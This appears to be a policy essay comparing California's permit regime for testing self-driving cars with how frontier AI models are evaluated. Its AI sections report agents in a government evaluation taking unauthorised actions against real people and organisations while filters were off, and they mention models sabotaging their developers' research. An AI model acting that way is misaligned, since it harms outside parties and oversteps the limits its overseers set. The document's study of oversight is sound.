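# Regulating the testing phase of frontier AI, not only its deployment

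## What counts as testing, for a vehicle and for an AI model

Most new products go through a testing phase, when people run the product to learn what it does before anyone approves or releases it for general use. The people most at risk during this phase are often the testers. But past a certain point, self-driving cars have to be tested in real traffic, which also puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk without their agreement. California and a number of other jurisdictions therefore license the testing as well as the finished product. A company must hold a testing permit, which allows it to run tests under stated conditions and which the regulator can restrict or withdraw.

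Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have started to pose a similar problem. Most AI rules take effect when a developer releases a model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing several frontier models when some of them took unauthorised action over the open internet against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting harm. The configurations under test were not for sale, so a rule that applies only from release would not have covered the incident.

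A road regulator and an AI company mean rather different things by "testing", and whether vehicle permits are any guide to such cases depends partly on that difference.

### From simulator to public road

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote its rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the testing rules, defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task for a sustained period, with or without a person at the wheel. The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to what is on it and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

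The rules use a scale of levels from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Levels 1 and 2 cover driver assistance and partial automation, where a person drives with help from the car. Under SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the system performs the complete driving task from Level 3 upwards. The upper levels differ mainly in what happens when something goes wrong. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system asks. At Level 4, the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, but it works only in certain conditions. At Level 5, it works more or less anywhere a person could drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels apply to features rather than cars, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable on a given trip.

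California's permit rules cover vehicles at Level 3 or above and vehicles designed with the goal of reaching those levels, so a company cannot avoid the rules by claiming a lower level. In deciding whether a vehicle qualifies, the DMV may consider the company's own demonstrations, other agencies' reports and press coverage.

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. Good test results inside the domain are weak evidence about performance outside it, because a car that drives well on dry suburban avenues may never have been tested in fog.

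Engineers test self-driving cars in stages, working up to public roads. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), from Alphabet's robotaxi company, lists three basic types of test for a complete system: simulation, closed course and public road. In simulation, the software drives a virtual car, and engineers can replay one awkward junction thousands of times with small changes. On a closed course, a real car meets staged scenes. The paper reports that Waymo had collected more than 40,000 of these scenes. Some depict events that staff had imagined but never seen on a public road. Others are mundane, such as following a large garbage truck down a narrow street while it stops every hundred feet and leaves empty bins around.

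Testing then moves to public roads, at first with a test driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who can take over at once. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the test driver's job involves watching the surroundings, how the steering and brakes are responding, and how the driving system is handling the situation, all at the same time. Waymo drove more than 2.7 million autonomous miles this way in San Francisco in 2021, including in dense traffic on Masonic Avenue and among Saturday-night crowds and road closures on Valencia Street (Waymo, 2022).

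In the last stage the driver's seat is empty, and staff elsewhere may send the car guidance or, in some set-ups, drive it remotely. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the order in which companies must take the road stages: first with a safety driver, then without one, and then as a commercial service. Companies continue to use the earlier methods after the later ones begin. Waymo used its San Francisco miles to measure how well its system drove, to train the system further, and to make its simulator more realistic.

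### The permit follows the place

California's DMV defines testing as "the operation of an autonomous vehicle on public roads" by a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees "for the purpose of assessing, demonstrating, and validating" what the driving system can do. The definition specifies a place, a group of people and a purpose, but the place matters most because a separate clause bars any motor vehicle from running in autonomous mode on a public road except as the rules permit. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by describing its purpose as something other than assessment. "Public road" includes streets, highways and off-street public car parks.

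A manufacturer needs no permit to test its vehicles in simulation or on a private track. But before the vehicles go on the road, the DMV requires the manufacturer to have tested them under controlled conditions that resemble each intended operational design domain, and to have reasonably concluded that they are safe to operate in it.

California applied the trigger literally in Contra Costa County, east of San Francisco. In 2016 the county's transport authority wanted to try small electric shuttles with no steering wheel, pedals or operator at two sites, a former naval base and a business park called Bishop Ranch. According to California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1592* (2016), it could already run them on the private roads at both sites and needed new legal authority only where public roads crossed them. The committee's analyst added that it might also need permission at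 the naval base if local government took over jurisdiction there, even though the shuttles would be the same. The legislature passed the bill, and the text in California Vehicle Code's *Section 38755* (2023), which has since expired, attached its insurance and disclosure conditions to driverless testing "on or across a public road".

Consent is a plausible reason for choosing this trigger, since people on a private track have generally agreed to be there, while those on a street haven't agreed to anything. But the edge of the public road is an imperfect proxy for consent. The California Legislature's *AB 1592* (2016) lists AT&T, GE and Toyota among the tenants of Bishop Ranch, and an office worker crossing one of its private roads had no more say in the matter than a pedestrian in San Francisco.

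The maturity of the product still determines which permit a company needs. The companion rules on deployment, also published as California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, now define deployment as operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. The older wording, preserved in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.02*, listed use by members of the public, sale, lease and carriage for a fee. Under the new wording, an autonomous car on a public road is either in an authorised test or in deployment, and it needs a permit either way.

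### Inside an evaluation

AI developers and outside bodies such as AISI learn what a model does through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Each attempt at a task is called a run. Some evaluations resemble a written exam and can hardly hurt anyone. The evaluations that can hurt people use agents, which are models that have a goal and tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and act over many steps without a person directing each one.

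AISI's July 2026 exercise was of this kind. It gave agents tasks such as finding a protected piece of data inside cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI put seven models through 122 runs to compare an existing range with a new one. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside.

It looks odd to an outsider that AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and behaviour, and had given the agents access to the open internet.

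Evaluators switch off filters because, if a filtered model fails to break into a network, they cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter got in the way. The difference matters because a determined attacker will look for ways round the filter, and someone who steals the model may be able to remove it. Testing without filters gives a result closer to the upper limit of what an attacker could do with the model. Evaluators allow internet access for a similar reason. A human attacker has it, so an agent without it may look weaker than it is. AISI's agents also needed to download tools for their task. AISI describes both choices as common practice in frontier evaluations.

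A robotaxi usually has more protection during testing than after deployment, because a trained person sits ready to take the wheel. An AI model, however, often has less protection during a capability evaluation than the version customers get. There are good reasons for this, but it means a model may be least restrained during testing.

A sandbox is roughly equivalent to a closed course, and a live internet connection is the closest equivalent to a public road. In the July case, AISI had opened the connection itself, and no agent broke out of the sandbox. But a car is either on a public road or off it, while internet access can range from two approved download sites to the entire internet. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations.

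### Four activities that people confuse

Much of the argument about "testing AI" mixes up activities that put different people at risk.

One kind of testing is a condition of releasing a product. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys are examples, and they exist mainly to protect the eventual user. AI companies' safety policies have relied heavily on the same idea, which they call pre-deployment testing.

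Rules on how a test is conducted protect people nearby while it runs, and they apply whether or not the product turns out to be any good. California can grant a testing permit for a car that is far from ready for sale, because the permit is meant for cars still in development.

Internal use means a developer's use of its own model for work such as writing code or running experiments, whether or not it ever releases the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that the analogy with ordinary products fails for internal use. A toy endangers few people before it leaves the factory, but someone might steal a powerful model before its release, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended and sabotage the company's research. A test just before release comes too late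 to address these risks. METR still considers such tests necessary, but it wants developers to check for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

That argument seems right but incomplete, because METR's list of dangers does not include the evaluation itself. Testing earlier and more often, on models whose safeguards are unfinished or switched off, would create more chances for accidents like the one AISI had, unless someone also attends to how evaluators run the tests.

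Deployment means making a system available to customers or the public. AISI uses the term more broadly, to include use inside AI labs and release to trusted partners as well as to the public. Separating internal use from deployment is more useful here, because a law that applies to deployment in the narrow sense may not cover internal use.

### Cases near the line

In California, a free robotaxi ride can count as testing, even if it looks like deployment to the passenger. The DMV allows members of the public to ride in a test vehicle as long as they pay no fee and the manufacturer receives no compensation for the ride. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises passenger services, makes the same distinction. Under CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company in a pilot programme must hold a DMV testing permit and may not charge passengers, while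 a company in a deployment programme may charge them.

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, has been testing and deploying at the same time. It was already giving the public free rides in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami when federal regulators cleared it to charge, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*. But it still lacked deployment permits from both California agencies, Quartz (2026) reported in July. By late November it had a paid service in Las Vegas and an early rider programme in San Francisco, but in Santa Monica it carried only employees, their families and friends, according to Hall (2026) in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*. Charging a fare doesn't change the danger to a pedestrian, and fortunately it makes little difference to the pedestrian's protection, because the car needs a permit either way.

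A limited preview of an AI model is harder to classify. If a developer gives fifty chosen companies access to a new model and watches how they use it, the developer learns from this, but the companies are using the model for their own purposes, which makes the preview a small-scale deployment. AISI also calls itself a trusted partner, but its access is different because it received the models in order to assess them. A preview customer is also not much like a passenger in a free robotaxi, who, under the DMV's definition, may summon the car and enter a destination but does not monitor or drive it. The customer may set an agent's goal, give it tools and connect it to live systems, which is closer to the operator's job.

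A duty to test before release does not apply to a research model that its developer never intends to release. Such a model might be "helpful-only", which METR describes, for image generators, as trained only to fulfil requests, without the usual protections. Evaluating the model is still testing, while using it to work on the company's code is internal use, and the same model could move from one to the other in an afternoon. The difficulty hardly arises with vehicles. California's definition of testing does not mention eventual sale, so even a prototype that will be scrapped needs a permit as soon as it enters a public street.

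The hardest case to classify is a training run in which an agent acts. Developers now train agents partly by having them attempt tasks and adjusting the model according to the results. Because the aim is to change the model rather than measure it, a definition of testing based on assessment and validation might well not cover it. Yet the agent does much the same things as in an evaluation, and METR notes that the risks from misdirected agents could arise even during training. Waymo's 2.7 million miles in San Francisco served both to improve its system and to measure it, but no one had to separate the two because all the miles were on public roads. If a rule for AI depended on purpose, a regulator would have to establish whether an agent was being trained or evaluated when it did something harmful, whereas a rule that depended on place would require the regulator to know whether the agent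 could reach systems belonging to anyone other than the developer.

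## What California requires before a self-driving car is tested on a public road

California's rules for self-driving cars apply only on public roads, so a company can develop one for years without asking the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for anything. Suppose a startup called Tamarack has done this. It has ten electric cars that drive themselves around an old airfield, and it wants to run them as robotaxis in Sacramento. Tamarack needs a testing permit before any of the cars drives itself on a public road, and a second permit before it can take the person out of the driver's seat.

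### From the 2012 statute to the 2026 rules

The permits are based on a 2012 statute, SB 1298, which left most of the detail to the DMV. The department had until January 2015 to adopt rules on licensing, bonding, testing and operation (Fortune, 2016). The first testing rules took effect in September 2014 and required a test driver in every car.

Uber soon disputed whether those rules applied to its cars. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without getting the $150 permit. The statute defined autonomous technology as technology that could drive a car without a person's active control or monitoring, and Uber argued that its cars fell outside this definition because they needed constant monitoring. The wording gave Uber some support, but any car in early testing needs monitoring, so the argument would have exempted most of the vehicles the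 rules were for. Twenty other companies had already taken out permits. After a week the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. Uber moved its tests to Arizona, where one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Uber's argument would probably fail under the current rules. They cover cars that a company designs with the goal of self-driving, regardless of what the cars can do today, and the California DMV says a car still counts as a test vehicle when a person is monitoring it. Police may impound an autonomous vehicle that has no permit.

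Until 2018, every test car needed someone in the driver's seat. The California DMV revised its draft rules for driverless cars twice in late 2017, and companies could apply for driverless testing permits from April 2018. In April 2026 the DMV rewrote the rules, adding minimum mileages, a mandatory safety case and penalties milder than suspension. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the new rules also lifted a ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more.

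These rules may not last in their present form. Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog, reports that the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or otherwise negate them.

### The first permit

Tamarack first applies to the DMV for a "drivered" testing permit. The $3,600 application fee covers ten cars and twenty test drivers, and the permit lasts two years.

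By this point Tamarack must have tested its cars under controlled conditions like those they will meet on the road. Sacramento gets thick ground fog in winter, so if Tamarack plans to drive in fog, it should have tested the cars in fog on the airfield, perhaps with dummies stepping out in front of them. The rules set no minimum number of hours or scenarios, and Tamarack decides when the cars are ready to leave the airfield. Controlled testing can reveal crude faults, such as failing to notice a parked truck, while the only people nearby work for the company.

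Tamarack's drivered permit covers any public road in the state, according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains the purpose of each rule. Tamarack could send a car to Los Angeles the following week if it had done the controlled testing for that kind of road. The DMV seems to be relying on the test driver to make this safe.

Tamarack must name each test driver to the DMV, and each driver needs an individual permit. For the past three years, the driver must have held a licence, had no more than one violation point, and not been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. A drink-driving conviction in the past ten years also disqualifies a driver. If a driver stops meeting these conditions, Tamarack must remove them from testing immediately.

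Tamarack writes its own training course and sends the DMV an outline. The course must include time behind the wheel with someone who knows the system well, and practice in recovering from dangerous situations. It must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology, which suggests that a new recruit should not supervise an early version of the software. Test drivers of heavy trucks must keep to the legal limits on working hours, but the testing rules contain no such limit for test drivers of cars. This looks like a gap, since watching a machine that is nearly always right is tedious, and a bored driver may react too late.

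Tamarack must also show that it could pay $5 million in court judgments for injury, death or property damage, using insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. Without this condition, someone injured by a startup's car might win in court and collect nothing, because the startup may have few assets. The sum is the same for ten cars as for a thousand, so it becomes less adequate as the fleet grows.

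Tamarack also has to give the make, model, identification number, licence plate and driving software version of every car. Someone with authority to bind the company signs this under penalty of perjury. The DMV wants the software version so that it can trace incidents to particular versions and see whether an update has made anything worse. It acknowledges that companies change their software often and describes the version number on the application as only "a marker in time", so Tamarack does not need a new permit for each update.

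The ban on charging passengers probably exists to stop a company from building a business on a car it has not yet shown to be ready. A company testing trucks, however, may charge for freight. The DMV made this change after observing that autonomous trucks in other states already hauled commercial loads during testing.

Finally, Tamarack must describe its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The DMV has ten business days to tell Tamarack whether the application is complete. It then reviews the substance. This review has no deadline because the DMV considers applications too different for a fixed timetable. If something is missing, the DMV gives Tamarack a reasonable time to supply it before refusing the permit.

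### Taking the driver out

To test without anyone in the driver's seat, Tamarack needs a driverless testing permit, and it must keep the first permit in force too. It can apply once its cars have driven 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with test drivers. It must have driven those miles on public roads in California, throughout the operational design domain in which it wants to go driverless. Ten cars covering 100 miles a day each would get there in fifty days. The thresholds for other vehicles differ, as California DMV sets out:

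| Vehicle | Autonomous miles with a test driver before a first driverless permit | Autonomous miles with a test driver before widening that permit |
|---|---|---|
| Car or other light vehicle | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle (top speed between 20 and 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000, of which up to 400,000 may be outside California | 250,000, of which up to 200,000 may be outside California |

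The California DMV gives truck companies credit toward their minimum mileage for testing in other states, because they were already testing there while California did not allow it. The roads must be comparable to those in the company's California application. Conditions need not be identical, but they should share features such as road type, speeds, climate and signage. Tamarack, as a car company, must drive all of its minimum mileage in California because the DMV considers places like San Francisco too complicated for out-of-state miles to count. It may still submit results from elsewhere, such as Phoenix, as further evidence.

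With its application, Tamarack submits its test record, including the miles each car has driven and the past year's crashes, system failures and episodes of hard braking. It also certifies that the cars are at Level 4 or 5.

Many of the remaining conditions make up for things the test driver used to do. A person in the car could notice that something was wrong, talk to a police officer or move the car out of the way of an ambulance. Without a driver, Tamarack needs a communication link to each car, over a network with a backup, and must continuously monitor the link and the car's status. It must also explain what the car will do if the link fails.

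Companies must also have staff who can help the car from a distance. The rules distinguish between a remote driver, who can steer and brake, and a remote assistant, who gives the car advice or a new goal. A remote driver needs an individual permit and a clean driving record, much like a test driver. The DMV originally wanted to require permits for remote assistants too, but dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants do not drive and that their turnover is high. Assistants still need training and a driving licence.

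Several of the requirements concern police and fire services. Since July 2026 a company applying to test driverless cars has had to certify that its staff will answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds. If officials tell it to keep its cars away from a burning building, for example, it must send that instruction to the fleet within two minutes. Tamarack must also publish a plan for first responders that explains how to tell whether the car is driving itself, how to disconnect the power, how to tow it, and where it is safe to cut into the body to free a passenger. At least ten business days before testing starts, Tamarack must tell every police and fire agency in the area where to find the plan. It must also offer them regular training.

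Tamarack must also give the local authorities written notice of the roads it will use, the start date, the days and times of testing, the number and type of vehicles, and a contact person. Sacramento can use this notice to prepare or to complain, but the testing rules give it no power to refuse the tests.

The driverless permit, unlike the drivered one, confines Tamarack to a stated operational design domain. The company has to list the conditions its cars can't handle and explain how a car that encounters them will safely leave autonomous mode. Suppose Tamarack's permit covers central Sacramento in clear weather, between six in the morning and ten at night. If it later wants to test driverless cars in fog, it must first apply to the DMV to modify the permit and get approval.

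Seven kinds of change require such an application: a different automation level, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new area, different days or hours, the removal or alteration of a restriction, and a new make or model of vehicle. The fee is $70, but the burden is mostly time, because the company first has to drive the further miles in the table with a test driver and describe its safety case again. New driving software is not on the list, even though it might change the car's behaviour more than an extra hour of evening operation would.

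Commercial deployment requires a separate permit after driverless testing, with its own mileage requirement. Inside Global Tech puts the total before driverless commercial deployment at 100,000 miles or more for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one.

### Restricting or stopping a test

Until 2026, by its own account, the DMV could only order a complete stop. This was still the case in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A regulator whose only penalty is severe may hesitate to use it on a moderate problem, or may use it when a milder one would have been enough.

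The DMV now has intermediate options. It can reduce the number of cars a company runs each day, limit the areas, roads or weather in which they run, or shorten their hours. It can also require a test driver or support staff in the car under certain conditions. If Tamarack's driverless cars kept stopping abruptly for shadows at dusk, the DMV could require test drivers in them from late afternoon and let the daytime tests continue. The DMV would have to lift the restriction once Tamarack sent data that satisfied it that the problem was fixed.

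For more serious problems, the DMV can suspend or revoke a permit. It can do so if the company breaks the rules, lets its insurance lapse, fails to answer a request for information or runs driverless cars outside their approved domain. It can also act when it has good cause to find that testing poses an unreasonable risk of injury or death, even if no one has been hurt. But as Inside Global Tech points out, the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so companies cannot be sure in advance what will count.

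The DMV normally gives 15 days' written notice before suspending or revoking a permit. It must act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured, or that a severe injury will get worse, before an investigation could be finished. A car that blocks an ambulance could make an injury worse in this sense even if it has hit nobody. A company can demand a hearing within 60 days. After a suspension, the company must stay off public roads until it has described how it dealt with the deficiencies.

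All of these penalties limit or withdraw permission to test. The testing rules contain no scale of fines, but that probably matters less than it would elsewhere, because a company loses something valuable every week it cannot test its cars on the road.

### What 50,000 miles can prove

The mileage threshold is a poor test of whether a car is safe. A short calculation shows that driving 50,000 miles without a crash would prove little about how likely the car is to crash.

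Suppose a car has the same small chance p of crashing in each mile, and one mile does not affect the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the crash rate at which the car would have only a 5% chance of driving n miles without a crash. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

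For 50,000 crash-free miles, the bound is 3/50,000 crashes per mile, or about one crash every 17,000 miles. American drivers had about 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013, or one every 530,000 miles. So even if Tamarack completed its 50,000 miles without a crash, its crash rate could still be about thirty times that of human drivers.

Driving 50,000 miles without a reported crash can't do much to separate safe cars from unsafe ones. On the same figures, a car that crashed exactly as often as people do would have about a 91% chance of passing that test, and a car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance.

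Test driving provides far weaker evidence about deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. The human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the rule of three again gives the result, since 3 divided by that rate is 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Tamarack's 50,000 miles could not rule out a death rate about 5,500 times the human one.

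Even 275 million miles of test-driving would show only that the car was no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing it was 20% better would take about 5 billion miles. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), a fleet that just met that target would be expected to kill about 43 people over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before vehicles go on sale.

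If anything, the rule of three overstates the evidence that Tamarack's car is safe. The test driver will have prevented some crashes, so the record reflects the car and the driver together, and the next permit removes the driver. The miles are also spread over different conditions. If 2% were in heavy rain, Tamarack has 1,000 miles of evidence about heavy rain, and the bound there is one crash every 333 miles. Finally, the calculation assumes that the car stayed the same throughout, but Tamarack was presumably improving its software. The version it wants to run without a driver may have driven only the last few thousand miles.

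The threshold can still help the DMV find problems that occur often. If Tamarack's software had a system failure every 5,000 miles on average, the company should see about ten in 50,000 miles and would be very unlikely to see none. The DMV would learn how often the failures happened and what caused them, which is enough to identify a car that is plainly not ready. The rules set no maximum number of failures, so the department makes that judgement.

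The DMV based the 50,000-mile threshold on testing data from earlier companies that had applied for driverless permits and got them, rather than on a level of risk that the public should accept. It says that the figure shows enough experience to apply, and that it will not rely on mileage alone. To claim with 95% confidence that its cars crash less often than the average American driver, a company would need about 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, and the claim would hold only while a test driver was watching.

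A longer minimum would help a bit. The 500,000 miles that the DMV requires for trucks would lower the bound to one crash every 167,000 miles, about three times the human rate for vehicles of all kinds. But no minimum that a startup could afford would be enough to show that a driverless car won't kill someone, so most of the evidence for that has to come from something other than miles driven.

### What the safety case adds, and who checks it

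The California DMV wants the safety case to be a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the company's engineering has kept the system from posing an unreasonable risk.

A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones that people can check. Tamarack might claim that its car will not hit a pedestrian in fog. To support this, it could argue that the car recognises fog, slows until it can stop within the distance it can see, and pulls over if the fog gets too thick. The first claim needs measurements from the sensors, the second needs braking tests on the airfield, and the third needs thousands of simulated trips. A reader who doubts the conclusion can find the step that looks weak. Perhaps Tamarack tried only one kind of fog, or its simulator makes pedestrians easier to see than they really are.

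The rules list fourteen topics for the company to address, including system design, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and incident investigation. Four, such as remote operations and dealings with first responders, apply only when there is no driver or at deployment. The company must also explain how it finds dangerous situations it has not yet thought of, which is probably the hardest part to do convincingly.

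The 2019 paper on road testing offers a way to quantify how much this kind of evidence can add to the miles driven. Its Bayesian method starts from how confident people have reason to be before the driving begins, then updates that confidence as the miles accumulate. With credit for earlier safety work, the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation can fall to 69 million.

A short calculation reproduces the lower figure. Suppose the engineering evidence justifies 90% confidence that the car is far safer than the human benchmark, and the remaining 10% is cautiously assigned to a car just worse than the benchmark. The odds of having the worse car are then 1 to 9, and 95% confidence requires odds of 1 to 19, which means multiplying them by about 0.47. After n miles without a death, the odds are multiplied by about e^(−np), where p is the human death rate per mile. This reaches 0.47 when np is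 about 0.75, so the company needs about 0.75/p miles, a quarter of the 3/p it would need with no prior evidence.

The same method shows that driving 50,000 miles adds very little evidence about deaths. If Tamarack starts with 90% confidence and drives that far without killing anyone, it ends with about 90.005%. Nearly all of its confidence was there before the cars left the airfield, so the safety case matters much more than the mileage. If the safety case contained an error, the absence of deaths would be very unlikely to reveal it.

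Giving credit for earlier work can increase the number of test miles needed if things go badly. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a fleet that has 43 deaths on the way to showing that it is 20% better than human drivers. Under the paper's cautious assumptions, the fleet would need 10 to 20 times as many miles as other statistical methods require. The paper defends this on public safety grounds, because the other methods can be optimistic without anyone noticing.

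An obvious objection is that someone has to estimate the 90%. A safety case does not produce a probability the way a road test produces a crash rate, and a company with investors waiting has a strong incentive to judge its own engineering favorably. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had worked on the problem thought it realistic to count the precautions that any developer takes before driving. But the researcher warned that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. A safety case is therefore useful only if someone other than the company examines it properly.

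In California, the DMV issues a testing permit only to a company with an adequate safety case. The federal approach is different. For nearly a decade, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments. According to Inside Global Tech, these are voluntary, the agency does not approve or comment on them, and companies have tended to write rather general descriptions of their products.

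The company gives the California DMV a description of its safety case and of the evidence behind it, but does not have to submit the evidence itself. The DMV accepted the argument that the full evidence might be too technical and voluminous to submit. It does not prescribe a standard for the safety case to meet, because it recognises several approaches rather than a single overarching one. It asks each company to explain which standards and methods it used. The DMV describes the arrangement as preserving self-certification, in which the company vouches for its own product.

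This is a reasonable way for a motor vehicle department to begin, since it probably has few people who could audit the internals of a machine-learning system. The DMV may bring in outside experts, who must keep the company's secrets, and it can ask for more information about an application or an incident. A good reviewer could do a lot with these powers, but the rules do not require an outside review, and a reviewer who reads only a summary may not find out that Tamarack tested only one kind of fog.

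The safety case can also go out of date. The DMV's first draft would have required companies to send a revised version within ten business days of certain material changes. Companies replied that it was unclear which changes were material and that supplying evidence for all of them would be a burden, and the DMV dropped the requirement. The DMV now sees a new description when a company applies for a permit, renews one or makes one of the seven listed changes, or when the DMV requests a description. Tamarack could therefore replace much of the software its safety case describes and keep testing, and the DMV might not read the new argument until it was investigating a crash.

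## How other countries and other fields license tests

California requires a permit, a safety case and a test driver before a car drives itself on a public road. Regulators elsewhere have set different rules for risky tests, varying who must ask permission, what the applicant must show before the first test, what limits the test, who watches it, and who can stop it.

A regulator has roughly three options for overseeing tests. It can approve each test in advance, ask only to be notified, or publish a code of practice and leave ordinary law to deal with anyone who ignores it.

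### Roads: Arizona, Britain, Germany and China

If Tamarack, the imaginary startup with ten robotaxis, had chosen Arizona instead of California, it would have had almost nothing to apply for. In 2015 Arizona's governor ordered state agencies to help companies test self-driving cars, and the state did not create a permit system. Arizona law treats a test car with a licensed driver in the seat much like any other car.

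A second order, in March 2018, covered cars that have no driver. The company must send the state's transport department a written statement that the car meets federal safety standards or has an exemption, can obey traffic law, will bring itself to a safe state if the system fails, and is properly registered and insured. The legislature put these terms into statute in 2021 and also required the company to give the police a plan for dealing with the car. Tamarack would not have to send test results or a safety case, or wait for a decision.

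Arizona can still stop a test. The governor suspended Uber's testing by letter in March 2018, eight days after one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian. But a state that requires no evidence before testing begins has little basis for stopping a test until something goes wrong.

Britain has no general testing permit either. The government's code of practice on automated vehicle trialling, first published in 2015, says a company may test on any public road if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator, who may be outside the vehicle, is ready to take control. The code also asks companies to train their safety drivers, record data, talk to road authorities and the emergency services, and publish a version of their safety case. These requests are not legally binding, although a court may hold it against a company if it ignored them. The government can revise a code quickly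 as the technology changes. The weakness is that a careless company can ignore the requests until there is a crash, while a careful one would probably do most of these things anyway.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a permit for carrying passengers. It covers both finished self-driving vehicles and vehicles on trial, and it exempts the holder from taxi, minicab and bus laws written for human drivers. Before granting a permit, the government must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities in the area. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, so a British city can block a robotaxi pilot, which Sacramento cannot do. The government brought these permits forward and planned the first pilots for spring 2026. It expects the Act's full authorisation scheme to be working in the second half of 2027. Trials that carry no passengers remain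 under the code.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a company to get approval from the Federal Motor Transport Authority before testing automated or autonomous driving functions that are still in development. The company may use the vehicle only for testing, and someone must supervise it the whole time. For an autonomous vehicle, this must be a technical supervisor, who has to be on site during tests but can work remotely once the vehicle has full approval. The authority can attach new conditions to a testing approval at any time.

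China's national rules, which three ministries issued in 2021, combine self-certification with local control. A company first tests its cars on a closed site. It then signs a safety declaration that names the roads, the period and the test drivers, and shows that it has at least 5 million yuan of insurance per vehicle. City or provincial authorities confirm the declaration, and the traffic police issue temporary number plates. If a test car causes a serious crash, the authorities can end the test and the police can take back the plates.

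The next stage, called "demonstration application", lets the cars carry people or goods. To reach it, the cars must have driven at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres (about 620 miles) in the area without a traffic offence or a crash that was their fault. By the rule of three, a clean record over that distance rules out little more than a crash rate above one every 207 miles, so the threshold can exclude only very unsafe cars.

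Some Chinese cities have added finer stages. Beijing moved the safety operator from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally out of the car. An operator in the passenger seat can still press an emergency stop, so the moves reduce protection gradually. In December 2025 China's industry ministry went beyond testing and gave two car models conditional approval to use Level 3 systems on specified roads.

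### Experimental aircraft

A new aircraft design can't get a standard airworthiness certificate until flight tests show that it meets the safety rules, but it can't legally fly without a certificate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) solves this problem by issuing experimental airworthiness certificates. *Subpart H—Airworthiness Certificates*, in the federal regulations (eCFR), allows them for purposes including research and development, showing compliance with the rules, and training crews. It also allows them for many uses other than testing, such as air racing and flying home-built aircraft.

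The applicant must state the purpose of the experiment, roughly how many flights or how much time it will take, and the areas the aircraft will fly over. A certificate for research and development lasts at most three years before renewal. The holder must let the FAA inspect the aircraft on request and surrender the certificate if the FAA suspends or revokes it.

A draft of the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft* instructs inspectors to check that the application has enough detail to set operating limits. They then inspect the aircraft and decide whether it is in a condition for safe operation. They also judge whether the proposed area suits the flights, and if it doesn't, they can ask for more information or refuse the certificate. California's DMV, by contrast, has no general duty to inspect the car.

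An experimental aircraft's first flights have the tightest limits. Under the operating rules in the eCFR as of June 2026, the aircraft had to stay inside an FAA-assigned area until it was shown to be controllable at all its normal speeds and in every manoeuvre it would perform, and to have no hazardous characteristics. Unlike California's count of miles, this test depends on particular facts about the aircraft. A pilot can establish many of them deliberately, by flying slowly, then faster, then through steeper turns.

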